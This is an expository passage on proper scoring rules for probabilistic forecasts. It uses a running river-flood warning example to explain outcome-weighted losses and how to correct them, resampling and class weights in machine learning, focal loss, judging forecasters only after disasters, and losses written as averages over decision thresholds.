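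Suppose the forecaster's belief about the level is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Reporting that curve gives an expected linear score of −0.282. Reporting a curve with the same centre but a standard deviation of 0.5 metres gives −0.357, and 0.1 metres gives −0.397. The score keeps improving towards −0.399 as the curve narrows, but no curve reaches that value. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that the linear score has no Bayes act among sufficiently rich collections of densities. The same is true of a meteorological score that rewards the probability placed within a fixed distance of the outcome. For that score, an evaluator could avoid the problem by asking for an interval instead of a density, as in the privacy example, because there is usually a most probable interval of a given length.

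The opposite incentive arises if the loss is the squared error divided by the stated variance. A forecaster whose real variance is 4 has an expected loss of 1 from an honest report, 0.1 from a stated variance of 40, and 0.01 from a stated variance of 400. A larger stated variance always lowers the expected loss, so there is no best report. If the evaluator sets a maximum variance, the best report is the right mean with that maximum. The construction then gives a proper loss, but it is the squared error divided by a constant, which doesn't depend on the stated variance.

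Restricting which reports are allowed can also leave a forecaster with no best report. Suppose a site uses absolute error and forbids only reports of exactly 0 and 1. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.3 can always lower the expected loss by reporting a number closer to 0, so no permitted report is best. If the site instead requires reports between 0.001 and 0.999 inclusive, the Bayes act is to report 0.001.

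With finitely many actions and finite expected losses, one action is always at least as good as the rest. For infinitely many actions, Brehmer and Gneiting give two sets of sufficient conditions. Both require the losses to have a lower bound and rule out losses that jump upwards when a sequence of actions reaches its limit. The first set also requires the actions to form a *compact* set, which for ordinary numbers means a bounded range that includes its endpoints. The second allows an unbounded range if the expected loss grows without limit as the actions become more extreme. Squared error for a single guess at the river level is an example, because the forecaster may name any number but extreme guesses have very large expected losses. The second set also requires any limit of permitted actions to be permitted, in a technical sense that matters mainly when the actions are whole distributions.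 Brehmer and Gneiting leave open which conditions are necessary.

Even when no action minimizes the expected loss, an evaluator may be able to pick, for every forecast, an action whose expected loss under that forecast is within 0.001 of the lower limit. Lying can then reduce the forecaster's expected loss by at most 0.001, because no action can bring it below that limit.

### The costs and the processing

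Ferrer and Ramos object that a loss built from a single table of costs tests the forecasts at only one operating point. They are right, and acting on the forecast first doesn't fix this, because it removes the forecaster's reasons to lie but adds no reason to be precise.

How much this matters depends on the decision. The flood grade is coarse because the authority can only warn or not warn. Suppose instead that it could choose any level of precaution a from 0 to 1, with a loss of a² on a dry day and (1 − a)² in a flood. The Bayes act would be to set a equal to the forecast, and the grade would be the Brier score. Cubed error and the boosting loss also allow a different response to every forecast.

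The evaluator also has to know the costs, but honest reporting is still optimal under mistaken costs if the evaluator uses the same ones to choose the action and score the forecast. Suppose the authority wrongly thinks that a missed flood costs 9 units instead of 4. It warns above 0.1 and charges the forecaster 1 for a false alarm and 9 for a miss. The town is then worse off when the probability is 0.15, because a warning has a real expected loss of 0.85, compared with 0.6 for doing nothing. Forecasters who are good at separating risks near 0.1 may also get better grades than those who are better near 0.2. Buja and colleagues observe that people often don't know the costs precisely, and prefer a loss that averages over a plausible range of them.

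The processing uses each forecast as stated, so it gives the best action only if the stated probability is right. The rules also have to include the processing before anyone makes a forecast. Suppose a competition has used raw cubed error for years and the organisers now want to regrade the old entries. A recorded forecast of 0.396 may come from somebody who believed 0.396, or from somebody who believed 0.3 and reported 0.396 to minimise their expected loss. The organisers should process the first entry and leave the second alone, but they can't tell the two apart from the record.

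## Losses that weight some outcomes more than others

Multiplying a strictly proper loss by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper. Suppose a missed flood costs a town four times as much as a false alarm, so the river authority multiplies the forecaster's loss by 4 whenever a flood comes, hoping to get better forecasts when they matter most. A forecaster who believes the probability of a flood is 0.3 then does best to report about 0.63.

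### How the weight moves the best report

Let k be the weight on a flood, and let a dry day have a weight of 1. The expected weighted loss of reporting q is

kp × L(q, 1) + (1 − p) × L(q, 0)

The multipliers kp and 1 − p don't add up to 1, but they do if we divide both by their sum. The multiplier for a flood then becomes

q* = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

and the multiplier for a dry day becomes 1 − q*. The expected weighted loss is therefore the ordinary expected loss of someone who believes q*, times kp + 1 − p. The report has no effect on that last factor, so if L is strictly proper, the only best report is the tilted probability q*.

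The formula is simpler in terms of odds, which are the probability of a flood divided by the probability of no flood. The tilted probability has k times the odds of the original. A belief of 0.3 has odds of 0.43, and four times that is 1.71, which corresponds to a probability of 0.632. Nothing in the argument depends on which strictly proper loss the authority started with, so the best report is the same for the Brier and log scores:

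| Report | Expected weighted Brier score | Expected weighted log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.651 | 1.694 |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 1.317 |
| 0.632 | 0.442 | 1.250 |
| 0.8 | 0.496 | 1.394 |

With more outcomes, the best report for each one is proportional to its weight times its probability. Suppose the forecaster believes that the probabilities of no flood, a minor flood and a severe flood are 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, and the authority gives severe floods a weight of 10 and the other outcomes a weight of 1. The best report is about 0.48, 0.17 and 0.34. Tilmann Gneiting and Roopesh Ranjan proved the same result for continuous quantities in 2011. Brehmer and Gneiting note that the loss is proper only if every outcome has the same weight.

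A proper loss stays proper when weighted if the weights depend only on what everyone knows before the forecast. The authority could multiply the loss by 4 on every evening when the river is high, whether or not a flood follows. This would multiply every report's expected loss by 4, so the honest report would still have the lowest expected loss.

### Tilting first, or untilting afterwards

The authority can make the weighted loss proper by tilting each forecast before scoring it. This is properization, with the tilted forecast as the Bayes act. A forecaster who believes 0.3 and reports it has an expected weighted Brier score of 0.442, the lowest possible. If they report 0.632 instead, the authority tilts it to 0.873, and the expected loss rises to 0.553. As long as both weights are positive, different forecasts have different tilted versions, so the new loss is strictly proper.

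Someone who has already trained a model on the weighted loss can undo the tilt afterwards by dividing the odds by k:

p = q / (q + k(1 − q))

The correction turns an output of 0.632 back into 0.3. It is right only for a model that has minimised the weighted loss. If a human forecaster ignored the weights and said 0.3, the correction would cut their forecast to 0.097.

The tilt also moves the cut-off. A tilted forecast is above 0.5 when its odds are above 1, which happens when the original odds are above 1/4, meaning the original probability is above 0.2. A cut-off of 0.5 on a model trained with a weight of 4 therefore matches the authority's real cost threshold. If the authority applied a cut-off of 0.2 to the tilted output, it would count the costs twice and warn whenever the real probability was above 1/17, or about 0.06, which is far too often.

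Even after the repair, the weight affects which errors raise the expected loss most. For the repaired Brier score with k = 4, the function w in the derivative test is 32/(1 + 3q)³, which is about 14.6 at a forecast of 0.1 and 0.63 at 0.9. A small error near 0.1 therefore raises the expected loss about 23 times as much as the same error near 0.9, whereas the two errors raise it equally under the ordinary Brier score. So putting more weight on floods makes the score more sensitive to errors about small flood risks. This may suit the authority, whose threshold is 0.2, but the phrase "count floods four times" doesn't make the effect obvious.

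### Outcomes with no weight

If dry days have a weight of zero, any forecaster who thinks a flood is possible does best by reporting 1. Tilting the forecasts first doesn't help, because every forecast above zero becomes 1 and receives a loss of zero whether or not it floods.

With more than two outcomes, giving one of them zero weight loses only some of the information in a forecast. Suppose one forecaster gives no flood, a minor flood and a severe flood probabilities of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01. If no flood has zero weight and the two kinds of flood have equal weight, then weighting the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 turns both forecasts into 5/6 for a minor flood and 1/6 for a severe one. The two forecasts therefore always get the same score, although one forecaster thinks a flood is five times as likely as the other does. Holzmann and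 Klar (2016), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, call such losses "proportionally locally proper", because they assess only the proportions among the outcomes that have weight.

Holzmann and Klar also show how to recover the lost information by adding a strictly proper score for whether the outcome falls in the region of interest. In the example, this means scoring the forecasts of whether there is a flood, which are 0.3 and 0.06. If both parts use the log score, a minor flood gives the first forecaster a loss of −ln(5/6) − ln 0.3, which equals −ln 0.25, the ordinary log score. In general, the total is the log score with all outcomes outside the region merged into one. Forecasters then have a reason to state the right probability for each outcome inside the region and the right total for those outside it, but no reason to divide that total correctly.

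Medical researchers face the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a study, because nobody knows how long those patients will survive. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) merges all the forecast's survival times past the end of the study into one outcome, as the study does. It then applies a proper score, which can reward accuracy only about what the study could have observed.

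### Judging forecasters only after disasters

Journalists often judge forecasts only after a disaster. This gives every uneventful day a weight of zero, so a forecaster who wants a good reputation should always predict a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir et al., 2015) collects such newspaper and television coverage of financial crises, storms and earthquakes. In the worst case, an Italian court in 2012 sentenced six scientists to prison over the lack of a warning before the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court acquitted them in 2015.

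Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a simulation. Each observation came from a bell curve with a variance of 2/3, whose mean varied from case to case. A perfect forecaster knew the mean and stated the right curve. An "unconditional" forecaster always stated the long-run distribution of observations. An "extremist" knew the mean but always added 2.5 to it. The table shows their average losses for all cases, for only the largest 5% of observations, and under the *censored likelihood* score, which merges all the smaller observations into one outcome.

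| Forecaster | Log score, all cases | Log score, largest 5% | Censored likelihood, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.164 |
| Unconditional | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.204 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 | 2.205 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall, but ranks first if the evaluator scores only extreme observations. The censored likelihood, which Cees Diks and colleagues proposed in 2011, also emphasizes large values but ranks the perfect forecaster first. Even when only extreme observations are scored, the extremist loses its advantage if the observations are easy to predict, because a perfect forecaster then anticipates most of the extremes.

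Selecting cases by the forecast doesn't cause this problem. An evaluator can still check calibration on only the days with high flood forecasts, because those forecasts imply how often floods should follow.

Gneiting and Ranjan's own remedy is to keep the yes-or-no questions in the continuous ranked probability score, such as "will the river stay below 3 metres?", but give more weight to those about great heights. Each weight depends on the question and not on how high the river rose, so honest reporting remains optimal. If only heights above 3 metres have weight, the score doesn't depend on how the forecaster divides the probability below 3 metres. But as Holzmann and Klar point out, putting weight only on a limited range, such as 3 to 4 metres, doesn't isolate that range. The forecast probability of staying below 3.5 metres includes everything below 3 metres, so probability placed outside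 the range still affects the score. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) describes software that computes this and several other weighted scores.

Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious remedy for single-number forecasts, such as "the river will reach 3.2 metres". *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) later offered one that keeps all the cases and changes the scoring function to emphasise the extremes.

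It is less clear whether proper weighted scores are better at identifying the better forecaster. If one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test between them uses the likelihood ratio, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The logarithm of that ratio is the difference between the forecasts' total unweighted log scores. Lerch and colleagues ran further simulations and found no systematic advantage for weighted scores even when both forecasts were wrong. Holzmann and Klar reply that the forecasts in those simulations were all correct in the part of the range that the weights ignored, so ignoring it couldn't help. They have in mind a forecast that is good for high rivers and poor for low ones, which a flood authority might reasonably prefer. Both sides seem right about the question they ask. Evidence from ordinary days helps to show which forecast is true, but an authority choosing a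 forecast for one purpose may want to disregard errors that will never affect it.

### Class weights, copied cases and base rates

Machine-learning researchers use outcome weights when one class is rare, often without intending to grade a forecaster. *Class-weighted cross-entropy* multiplies each case's log loss by a weight for its class. Suppose floods followed 30 of 100 evenings, and a model must give the same flood probability every evening. With a weight of 4 on floods and 1 on no flood, the model minimises the total loss by giving 120/190, or 0.632.

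Changing the data has the same effect. *Oversampling* adds copies of the rare cases, so three extra copies of every flood evening give 120 flood records and 70 dry ones. *Undersampling* deletes common cases, so keeping one dry evening in four leaves about 30 flood records for every 17.5 dry ones. Both produce 0.632 again, although undersampling throws away information. *Boosted Classification Trees and Class Probability/Quantile Estimation* (Mease, Wyner and Buja, 2007) follows a 2001 paper by Charles Elkan in explaining that changing the base rate, changing the ratio of costs and moving the cut-off are equivalent. *Learning cost sensitive binary classification rules* (Rybizki, 2014) describes adjusting the base rates as the common way to handle unequal costs.

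The untilting formula therefore corrects for resampling, with k equal to the odds of the event in the training data divided by its odds in the real population. If 1% of evenings have floods and the training data are resampled so that half do, k is 99. A model output of 0.5 then corresponds to a real probability of 0.01, and an output of 0.9 to about 0.08. An insurer who used the 0.9 without correcting it would overestimate the risk about elevenfold.

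The same formula can adapt a model to a place with a different base rate, as Marco Saerens and colleagues described in 2002. Suppose floods followed 10% of evenings in the training data but follow only 2% in another town. The odds of a flood there are about 0.18 times as high, so an output of 0.3 becomes 0.073. This correction applies Bayes' rule and assumes that flood evenings look the same in both towns, and that dry evenings do too. If the second town has higher river banks, its floods follow higher river levels, and a correction based only on base rates cannot account for that.

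Image classifiers often have hundreds of classes to recognise, some with very few examples. *Logit adjustment* deliberately shifts their forecasts towards rarer classes by dividing each class's probability by the class's frequency in the training data, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) credits the method to Menon and colleagues in 2021 and derives it from Bayes' rule. Suppose 95% of the training photos show sparrows and 5% show kites, and the model gives a probability of 0.2 that a new photo shows a kite. The adjusted probability is about 0.83, which would be right if kites and sparrows were equally common. Choosing the class with the highest adjusted probability minimises the average of the error rates for the two birds, but a birdwatcher who sees sparrows far more often should still use 0.2 as the probability of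 a kite.

Logit adjustment works only as well as the probabilities it starts from. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) states this as a "calibration assumption", which requires the model to match the true class probabilities in the training population. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) adds that a few training images may not represent a rare class well, which would also break the assumption that each class looks the same in training and in use.

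### Focal loss

*Focal loss* uses a weight that depends on the forecast. If r is the probability that the model gave to what happened, the loss is

f(r) = −(1 − r)^γ × ln r

where γ is a number that the user chooses. With γ = 0 this is the log score. With γ = 2, a case to which the model gave 0.9 has a weight of 0.01, while one to which it gave 0.1 has a weight of 0.81, so training concentrates on cases that the model still gets wrong. Lin and colleagues introduced the loss in 2017 for detecting objects in images, where most of the candidate regions are easy background.

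The tilting formula doesn't apply, because changing the report also changes the weight. For two outcomes, the best report satisfies

p × f′(q) = (1 − p) × f′(1 − q)

In *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (2020), Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues prove that focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above zero. With two outcomes, focal loss moves the best report towards 1/2 unless the belief is 0, 1/2 or 1. With γ = 2, for example, the best report is about 0.31 for a belief of 0.1, about 0.42 for 0.3 and about 0.69 for 0.9. With many outcomes, focal loss can also make the best report too confident.

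Focal loss doesn't change the order of the outcomes, so the one given the highest probability is still the most probable. For other decisions, the probabilities can be misleading. If the river authority applied its cut-off of 0.2 to a model trained with γ = 2, it would warn even when the real probability was only 0.1. To warn at a real probability of 0.2, it would need a cut-off of about 0.37.

Solving the equation for p recovers the true probability exactly, without any new data, and Charoenphakdee and colleagues give a version for any number of outcomes. On artificial data with known probabilities, this correction removed almost all the error. On real images, the correction improved the calibration of networks that read house numbers but worsened it for the same kind of network after standard training on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs. Charoenphakdee and colleagues suggest that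 large networks fit their training labels too closely and become overconfident, and that focal loss offsets this. Their experiments fit this explanation. Without the correction, the best γ on CIFAR10 was 0 for the smallest network and 2 for the largest, and it rose to 3 when the largest network was trained on only a tenth of the data.

An improper loss can also compensate for errors in the data. In *Being Properly Improper*, Sypherd, Nock and Sankar (2021) study losses with an adjustable setting that can turn a distorted probability back into the right one. They prove that focal loss cannot do this for every distortion, but that *α-loss* can. The best report under α-loss is the distorted probability with its odds raised to the power α. For the flood sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, setting α to about 1.28 turns the recorded 0.34 back into 0.3. But a true probability of 0.1 is recorded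 as 0.18 and needs an α of about 1.45, so no single setting is exactly right every evening. If the authority knows the sensor's error rate, adjusting the forecasts for it directly is simpler.

### What resampling does to real models

In large samples, resampling should shift a model's probabilities by a known amount, and the correction should restore them. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested resampling on ten medical datasets covering 605,842 patients. They trained each model on the original data and again after balancing the classes by oversampling, undersampling or SMOTE, which creates artificial rare cases by interpolating between real ones. Balancing hardly changed how well the models ranked patients by risk (AUC-ROC typically changed by between −0.002 and −0.01), but it typically raised the Brier score by between 0.029 and 0.080.

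For simple models, the distortion is almost exactly as large as the formula predicts. In one dataset, 11.1% of 4,407 patients had coronary artery disease, so balancing the classes makes k equal to 8. The logarithm of the predicted odds should then be too high by ln 8, or 2.08. Andersen and colleagues used *logistic regression*, which models the log odds as a weighted sum of the inputs, and measured an excess of 2.08 after oversampling, 2.12 after undersampling and 2.05 after SMOTE. The Brier score rose from 0.089 to about 0.20 in all three cases. Dividing the predicted odds by 8 should correct most of this error.

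Resampling affects flexible models less predictably. A model that combined many decision trees to predict death within 48 hours in intensive care had a Brier score of 0.034 on the original data and 0.155 after undersampling, but only 0.037 after oversampling. The likely reason, which Mease and colleagues had given nearly twenty years earlier, is that some methods depend mainly on which distinct cases are in the data, so extra copies have less effect than the theory suggests. The correction would then make the predictions worse. It would divide the odds by about 21 and turn a stated risk of 0.3 into 0.02, even though the odds after oversampling were only about two and a half times too high on average.

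In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested the correction using five datasets and two kinds of tree-based model, and measured the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Across all datasets and models, this gap averaged 0.052 without resampling, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE, 0.064 with oversampling and 0.186 with undersampling. When Liu applied the base-rate correction after SMOTE for one of the two kinds of model, the gap rose from 0.090 to 0.096. Recalibration learned from held-out data reduced it to 0.026.

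Liu's explanation is that SMOTE changes what the rare cases look like as well as how many there are, so correcting for the base rate alone can't be enough. That is plausible, but the test was hard for a base-rate correction to pass. This kind of model already had a gap of 0.082 before any resampling, and a base-rate correction can't be expected to remove errors that resampling didn't cause, whereas recalibration can deal with errors from any source.

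The dataset with the rarest event had 34 positive cases among 2,417, and undersampling raised the gap there from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mostly to the tiny training set of about 50 cases, because another model trained on a balanced sample of the same size did equally badly. But that sample had the same distorted base rate. A model that learned nothing from 50 balanced cases except their base rate would predict 0.5 for every case, when the real frequency was 1.4%. The distorted base rate alone could therefore explain a gap of this size.

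Liu also recommends class weights for people who need calibrated probabilities, because the weights did so little damage in the experiment. This advice is risky, because weighting a class gives the loss the same minimum as adding copies of that class's examples. A model that fits the weighted loss well will therefore have probabilities skewed toward the classes with more weight. The small effect in the experiment probably means that the weights had little influence on how these tree models were fitted.

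*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) summarises simulations by Carriero and colleagues (2025) in which models trained without resampling were always at least as well calibrated as those trained with it, and recalibration didn't always repair the resampled models. The review also cites earlier work on logistic regression in which moving the cut-off improved the balance between missed cases and false alarms as much as resampling did. If the original model gives good probabilities, moving the cut-off is simpler and leaves those probabilities intact.

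Resampling is more useful when a method classifies well but gives poor probabilities. Mease and colleagues simulated 1,000 points with known probabilities and trained two versions of boosting on them. After 5 rounds, the estimated probabilities were reasonable. After 800 rounds, one version gave almost every point a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1, although it still drew the boundary at 0.5 accurately. Dividing the odds by 4 barely changes such extreme outputs, lowering 0.999 only to 0.996. Mease and colleagues instead trained a separate classifier for each of many cut-offs, resampling the data in a different ratio each time, and combined the yes-or-no answers into a probability. The results compared well with those of other methods.

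Few researchers who propose or test resampling methods check what happens to the probabilities. None of the 71 empirical studies covered by *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* reports a measure of calibration. The problem can easily go unnoticed. In Liu's results, for example, F1 rose slightly under every form of resampling, and most under undersampling, which did by far the most damage to the probabilities.

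## Strictly proper scores as averages over many decisions

The river authority acts when the probability of a flood is above 0.2, but other readers of the same forecast have other thresholds. A hospital that needs a full day to move its patients might act at 0.02, while a farmer with a few sheep near the bank might wait until 0.6. A loss based on only one of these decisions can't be strictly proper, but an average of such losses over enough thresholds can be. With two outcomes, essentially every proper loss, including the Brier and log scores, is a weighted average of these single-threshold losses.

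### Adding up the decisions

Decisions with different stakes are easier to compare if the costs of the two errors add up to 1. A false alarm then costs c, the cost threshold, and a miss costs 1 − c. The authority's costs of 1 and 4 become 0.2 and 0.8.

Suppose the forecast is 0.3 and many people rely on it, with thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each person acts if the forecast is above their own threshold c. If a flood comes, those with thresholds below 0.3 have acted and lose nothing, while each of the others loses 1 − c, so the average loss is 0.245. If the day is dry, each person who acted loses c and the others lose nothing, so the average loss is 0.045. The Brier score is 0.49 for a flood and 0.09 for a dry day, exactly twice the average loss in each case.

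Now let w(c) be the weight on threshold c. Adding up the weighted threshold losses gives

L(q, 1) = ∫ (1 − c) w(c) dc, with c running from q to 1

L(q, 0) = ∫ c w(c) dc, with c running from 0 to q

With a constant weight of 2, these integrals equal (1 − q)² and q², which is the Brier score. If w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), the integrands simplify to 1/c and 1/(1 − c), and the integrals equal −ln q and −ln(1 − q), which is the log score. Misclassification error puts a weight of 2 on the threshold 0.5 and none on any other.

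This w is the same function as in the derivative test, where the slopes of a smooth proper loss were q × w(q) and −(1 − q) × w(q). Integrating those slopes recovers the loss, apart from a constant for each outcome. Buja and colleagues trace the result to the 1966 paper on examinations by Shuford, Albert and Massengill, to Savage, and in its most general form to Mark Schervish in 1989. Schervish's version also covers losses that jump, by allowing lumps of weight at single thresholds. The weight need only be finite between any two thresholds strictly inside the range, so the total may be infinite, as it is for the log score. If the integral of c(1 − c)w(c) is also finite, a perfect forecast can have a loss of zero. Buja and colleagues know of no proposed loss that fails this condition.

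The representation also shows where strictness comes from. Two forecasts lead to different actions only for people whose thresholds lie between them. If the true probability is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)c and not acting has an expected cost of p(1 − c), so the wrong choice wastes |c − p|. The extra expected loss from reporting q is therefore

d(q, p) = ∫ |c − p| w(c) dc, over the thresholds between p and q

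This is positive for every false report exactly when every interval of thresholds has some weight. Nine thresholds at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 are not enough, because forecasts of 0.31 and 0.39 lead to the same nine actions. A small weight at every fraction (1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4 and so on) is enough, even though the weight isn't spread smoothly, because there is a fraction between any two different probabilities.

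Proper losses can rank forecasts differently because they give different weights to decision thresholds. When the true probability is 0.3, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5 have the same expected Brier score, but 0.5 has the better expected log score. People with thresholds between 0.1 and 0.3 make the wrong decision if they use the forecast of 0.1, as do people with thresholds between 0.3 and 0.5 if they use the forecast of 0.5. The Brier score weights the two groups equally, while the log score gives more weight to the first. If one forecaster has a lower average loss than another at every threshold, that forecaster does at least as well under every proper loss. Some statisticians therefore prefer to plot the average loss against the threshold, in a Murphy diagram, rather than reduce it to one number.

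With more than two outcomes, we can ask a separate yes-or-no question about each one, such as "should we prepare for a severe flood?" Schneider and colleagues show that, for every question, the Brier score summed over classes puts a weight of 2 on each threshold c, and the log score puts a weight of 1/c on it. The derivation for the log score relies on the probabilities adding up to 1. Some proper losses are not averages of this kind. For example, misclassification error with three outcomes depends on how their probabilities compare with one another, which separate thresholds can't capture.

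### Why the weights depend on the scale of the costs

Ferrer and Ramos give different weights only because they scale the costs differently. They set the cost of a false alarm to 1/(1 − c) and the cost of a miss to 1/c, so the two costs have the same ratio as before but no longer add up to 1. With this scaling, cross-entropy is the average with uniform weight, and the Brier score is the average with weight proportional to c(1 − c), which is largest for thresholds near 0.5.

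| Threshold | False alarm and miss, costs adding up to 1 | False alarm and miss, Ferrer and Ramos |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 and 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.11 and 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 and 0.99 | 1.01 and 100 |

Their losses are larger by a factor of 1/(c(1 − c)), so their weights must be smaller by the same factor. The log score's weight of 1/(c(1 − c)) becomes 1, and the Brier score's weight of 2 becomes 2c(1 − c).

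The Brier score therefore treats all decisions equally if the costs of the two errors always add up to the same amount, but not in general. If a false alarm always costs 1 unit and only the cost of a miss varies, the score's weight on threshold c is 2c, so people with high thresholds count for more. The choice of scale depends on the actual stakes for people with different thresholds and can't be settled by mathematics alone.

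### How much a wrong forecast can cost

Suppose someone acts on a forecast q when the true probability is p. They waste nothing unless their threshold lies between p and q, in which case they waste |c − p|, which can't be more than |p − q|. So with costs that add up to 1,

expected waste ≤ |p − q| = √(excess Brier score)

because the excess Brier score, the part due to the error in the forecast, is (p − q)². If the true probability is 0.3 and the forecast is 0.1, the river authority fails to warn. It has an expected loss of 1.2 units instead of 0.7. On the scale where its costs add up to 1, this waste of 0.5 units is 0.1, and the limit is 0.2.

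The same limit holds for averages, since the average of |p − q| is at most the square root of the average of (p − q)². If a model's expected Brier score is 0.0025 higher than that of the true probabilities, anyone who acts on its forecasts wastes at most 0.05 per case on average, whatever their threshold is and even if it changes from case to case. For the authority this is 0.25 units per evening. The log score gives a similar limit. Its weight is never below 4, twice the Brier score's weight, so the excess log score is at least twice the excess Brier score, and the average waste is at most the square root of half the excess log score. Buja and colleagues derive bounds on the loss from decisions for proper scores in general, extending earlier results that assumed the two errors were equally serious.

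One problem is that nobody observes the excess in real data, because the average score also depends on how hard the events were to predict.

The limit can also allow a large loss when one error is far worse than the other. Suppose the hospital loses 1 unit from a false alarm and 99 from a miss, so its threshold is 0.01. If the true probability is 0.06 and the forecast is 0.01, the hospital does nothing and has an expected loss of 5.94 units. Moving the patients would have reduced the expected loss to 0.94. The forecast therefore adds 5 units to the expected loss, although the excess Brier score is only 0.0025. The excess log score is 0.059, more than twenty times as large, so the log score is much more likely to reveal a forecaster who makes errors like this.

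### Tailoring a loss to the decision

Anyone who cares mostly about one range of thresholds can put most of the weight there. Buja and colleagues call this *tailoring* and propose weights of the form

w(c) = c^(α − 1) × (1 − c)^(β − 1)

Setting α and β to 0 gives the log score, and setting both to 1 gives half the Brier score. Choosing α and β so that α/(α + β) equals a given threshold tailors the loss to that threshold. Larger values with the same ratio concentrate the weight more tightly, and in the limit all the weight is on the decision at that threshold. Buja and colleagues use α = 1 and β = 3 for a threshold of 0.25. The river authority could use α = 2 and β = 8 for its threshold of 0.2. The table shows the weight that four losses put on various thresholds, relative to the weight each puts on 0.2.

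| Threshold | Brier score | Log score | Boosting loss | Tailored, α = 2 and β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 16 | 65 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.8 | 2.4 | almost 0 |

The boosting loss puts even more weight on extreme thresholds than the log score does. Buja and colleagues conclude that boosting probably succeeds despite its loss function. They also warn that a loss that puts heavy weight on both extremes can lead to poor classification at both.

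The crude flood model from earlier must give high-river evenings exactly twice the flood probability of low-river ones. Fitting it with the Brier score led the authority to warn every evening, with an expected loss of 0.74. With the tailored loss, the fitted probabilities are about 0.165 for low-river evenings and 0.330 for high-river ones. The authority then warns only when the river is high, and its expected loss falls to 0.29, the lowest possible.

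The improvement disappears if the threshold changes. Suppose the town builds the wall, which reduces the loss from a missed flood to 1.5 units and so raises the threshold to 0.4. With the tailored model, the authority now never warns, and its expected loss is 0.39. The Brier model gives high-river evenings a flood probability of 0.408, so with that model the authority would warn on those evenings and its expected loss would be 0.265. The tailored forecasts are good enough for the old decision, but neither is close to the true probabilities of 0.02 and 0.5.

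Buja and colleagues expect tailoring to help most when the model is too simple to match the true probabilities, as linear models often are. They expect it to help less with flexible methods such as boosting, which can come close to the true probabilities at every threshold. They show tailoring working on an artificial dataset that David Hand and Veronica Vinciotti designed in 2003, and on a well-known real dataset. Hand and Vinciotti fitted a logistic regression repeatedly, each time giving more weight to cases whose current forecast was near the threshold. Buja and colleagues show that this amounts to minimising a tailored proper loss. They suggest choosing how tightly to concentrate the weight around the threshold by testing the resulting decisions on held-out data.

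Buja and colleagues found one use for tailoring the loss in decision trees, which are flexible enough that tailoring should otherwise do little for them. A loss that puts increasing weight on larger probabilities produces lopsided trees that split off one group of cases after another, and these trees are unusually easy to interpret.

A blunter way to tailor a score is to drop some thresholds altogether. Schneider and colleagues mention a clipped Brier score, proposed by Flores and colleagues, that counts only thresholds relevant to the decision. If those thresholds run from 0.05 to 0.4, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 always get the same loss, so the clipped score is proper but not strictly proper. Anyone with a threshold in that range would make the same decision with either forecast, so they would lose nothing by not knowing which was right.

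### Do the common scores weight the wrong decisions?

Schneider and colleagues use the representation to test any measure of forecast quality. They start with a family of decisions, such as all yes-or-no decisions with thresholds between 0 and 1. A measure is *decision-aligned* with the family if there is a fixed set of weights on the decisions such that, whatever the outcomes, the measure ranks forecasters exactly as their weighted average losses do, including ties.

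The Brier score, the log score and accuracy can each be written in terms of the average loss from yes-or-no decisions made separately about each case. Calibration error can't, and neither can measures of how well a model's uncertainty picks out its own mistakes. When each case is decided separately, the effect of improving one forecast doesn't depend on the other forecasts. With calibration error it can, because an error in one forecast can cancel an error in another.

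None of these measures passes when someone has to select a fixed number of cases, such as the ten patients who will get intensive-care beds. The proof uses the extreme case where no patient needed a bed. Every selection was then equally good, but forecasters who gave lower probabilities still get better Brier and log scores. For numerical predictions with an option to abstain, the log score passes only if the stated variance has a minimum. Even then, its weights are largest where the penalty for abstaining is smallest.

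Schneider and colleagues still consider the weights behind all three measures that pass the test "pathological". The weights are concentrated on a single decision for accuracy, are uniform for the Brier score, and grow without limit at the extremes for the log score. At the extremes, one kind of error adds almost nothing to the loss, so they argue that a trivial policy such as always acting is good enough there. They also doubt that properness is worth much in a benchmark, because the true probabilities are unknown, so nobody can tell whether a model has reached the minimum expected loss.

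They propose choosing the decisions and weights openly instead. For yes-or-no decisions, they weight the thresholds using the formula that Buja and colleagues proposed, with α = 2 and β = 10. The middle 90% of the weight lies on thresholds from about 0.033 to 0.364, where the loss from a miss falls from 29 to 1.7 times the loss from a false alarm. Having a single best action for each decision under every forecast is not enough to make such a measure strictly proper, although they say it is. A decision with only one available action meets this condition but gives every forecast the same loss. Their measure for yes-or-no decisions is still strictly proper, because every interval of thresholds has some weight.

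In their main experiments, Schneider and colleagues compared ten classifiers on five datasets, and ten models for numerical predictions on another five. They checked how closely each measure's ranking of the models matched the ranking by actual losses from decisions. The new measures matched best, but this is weak evidence for them, because the experiments used the same kinds of decision that the measures average over.

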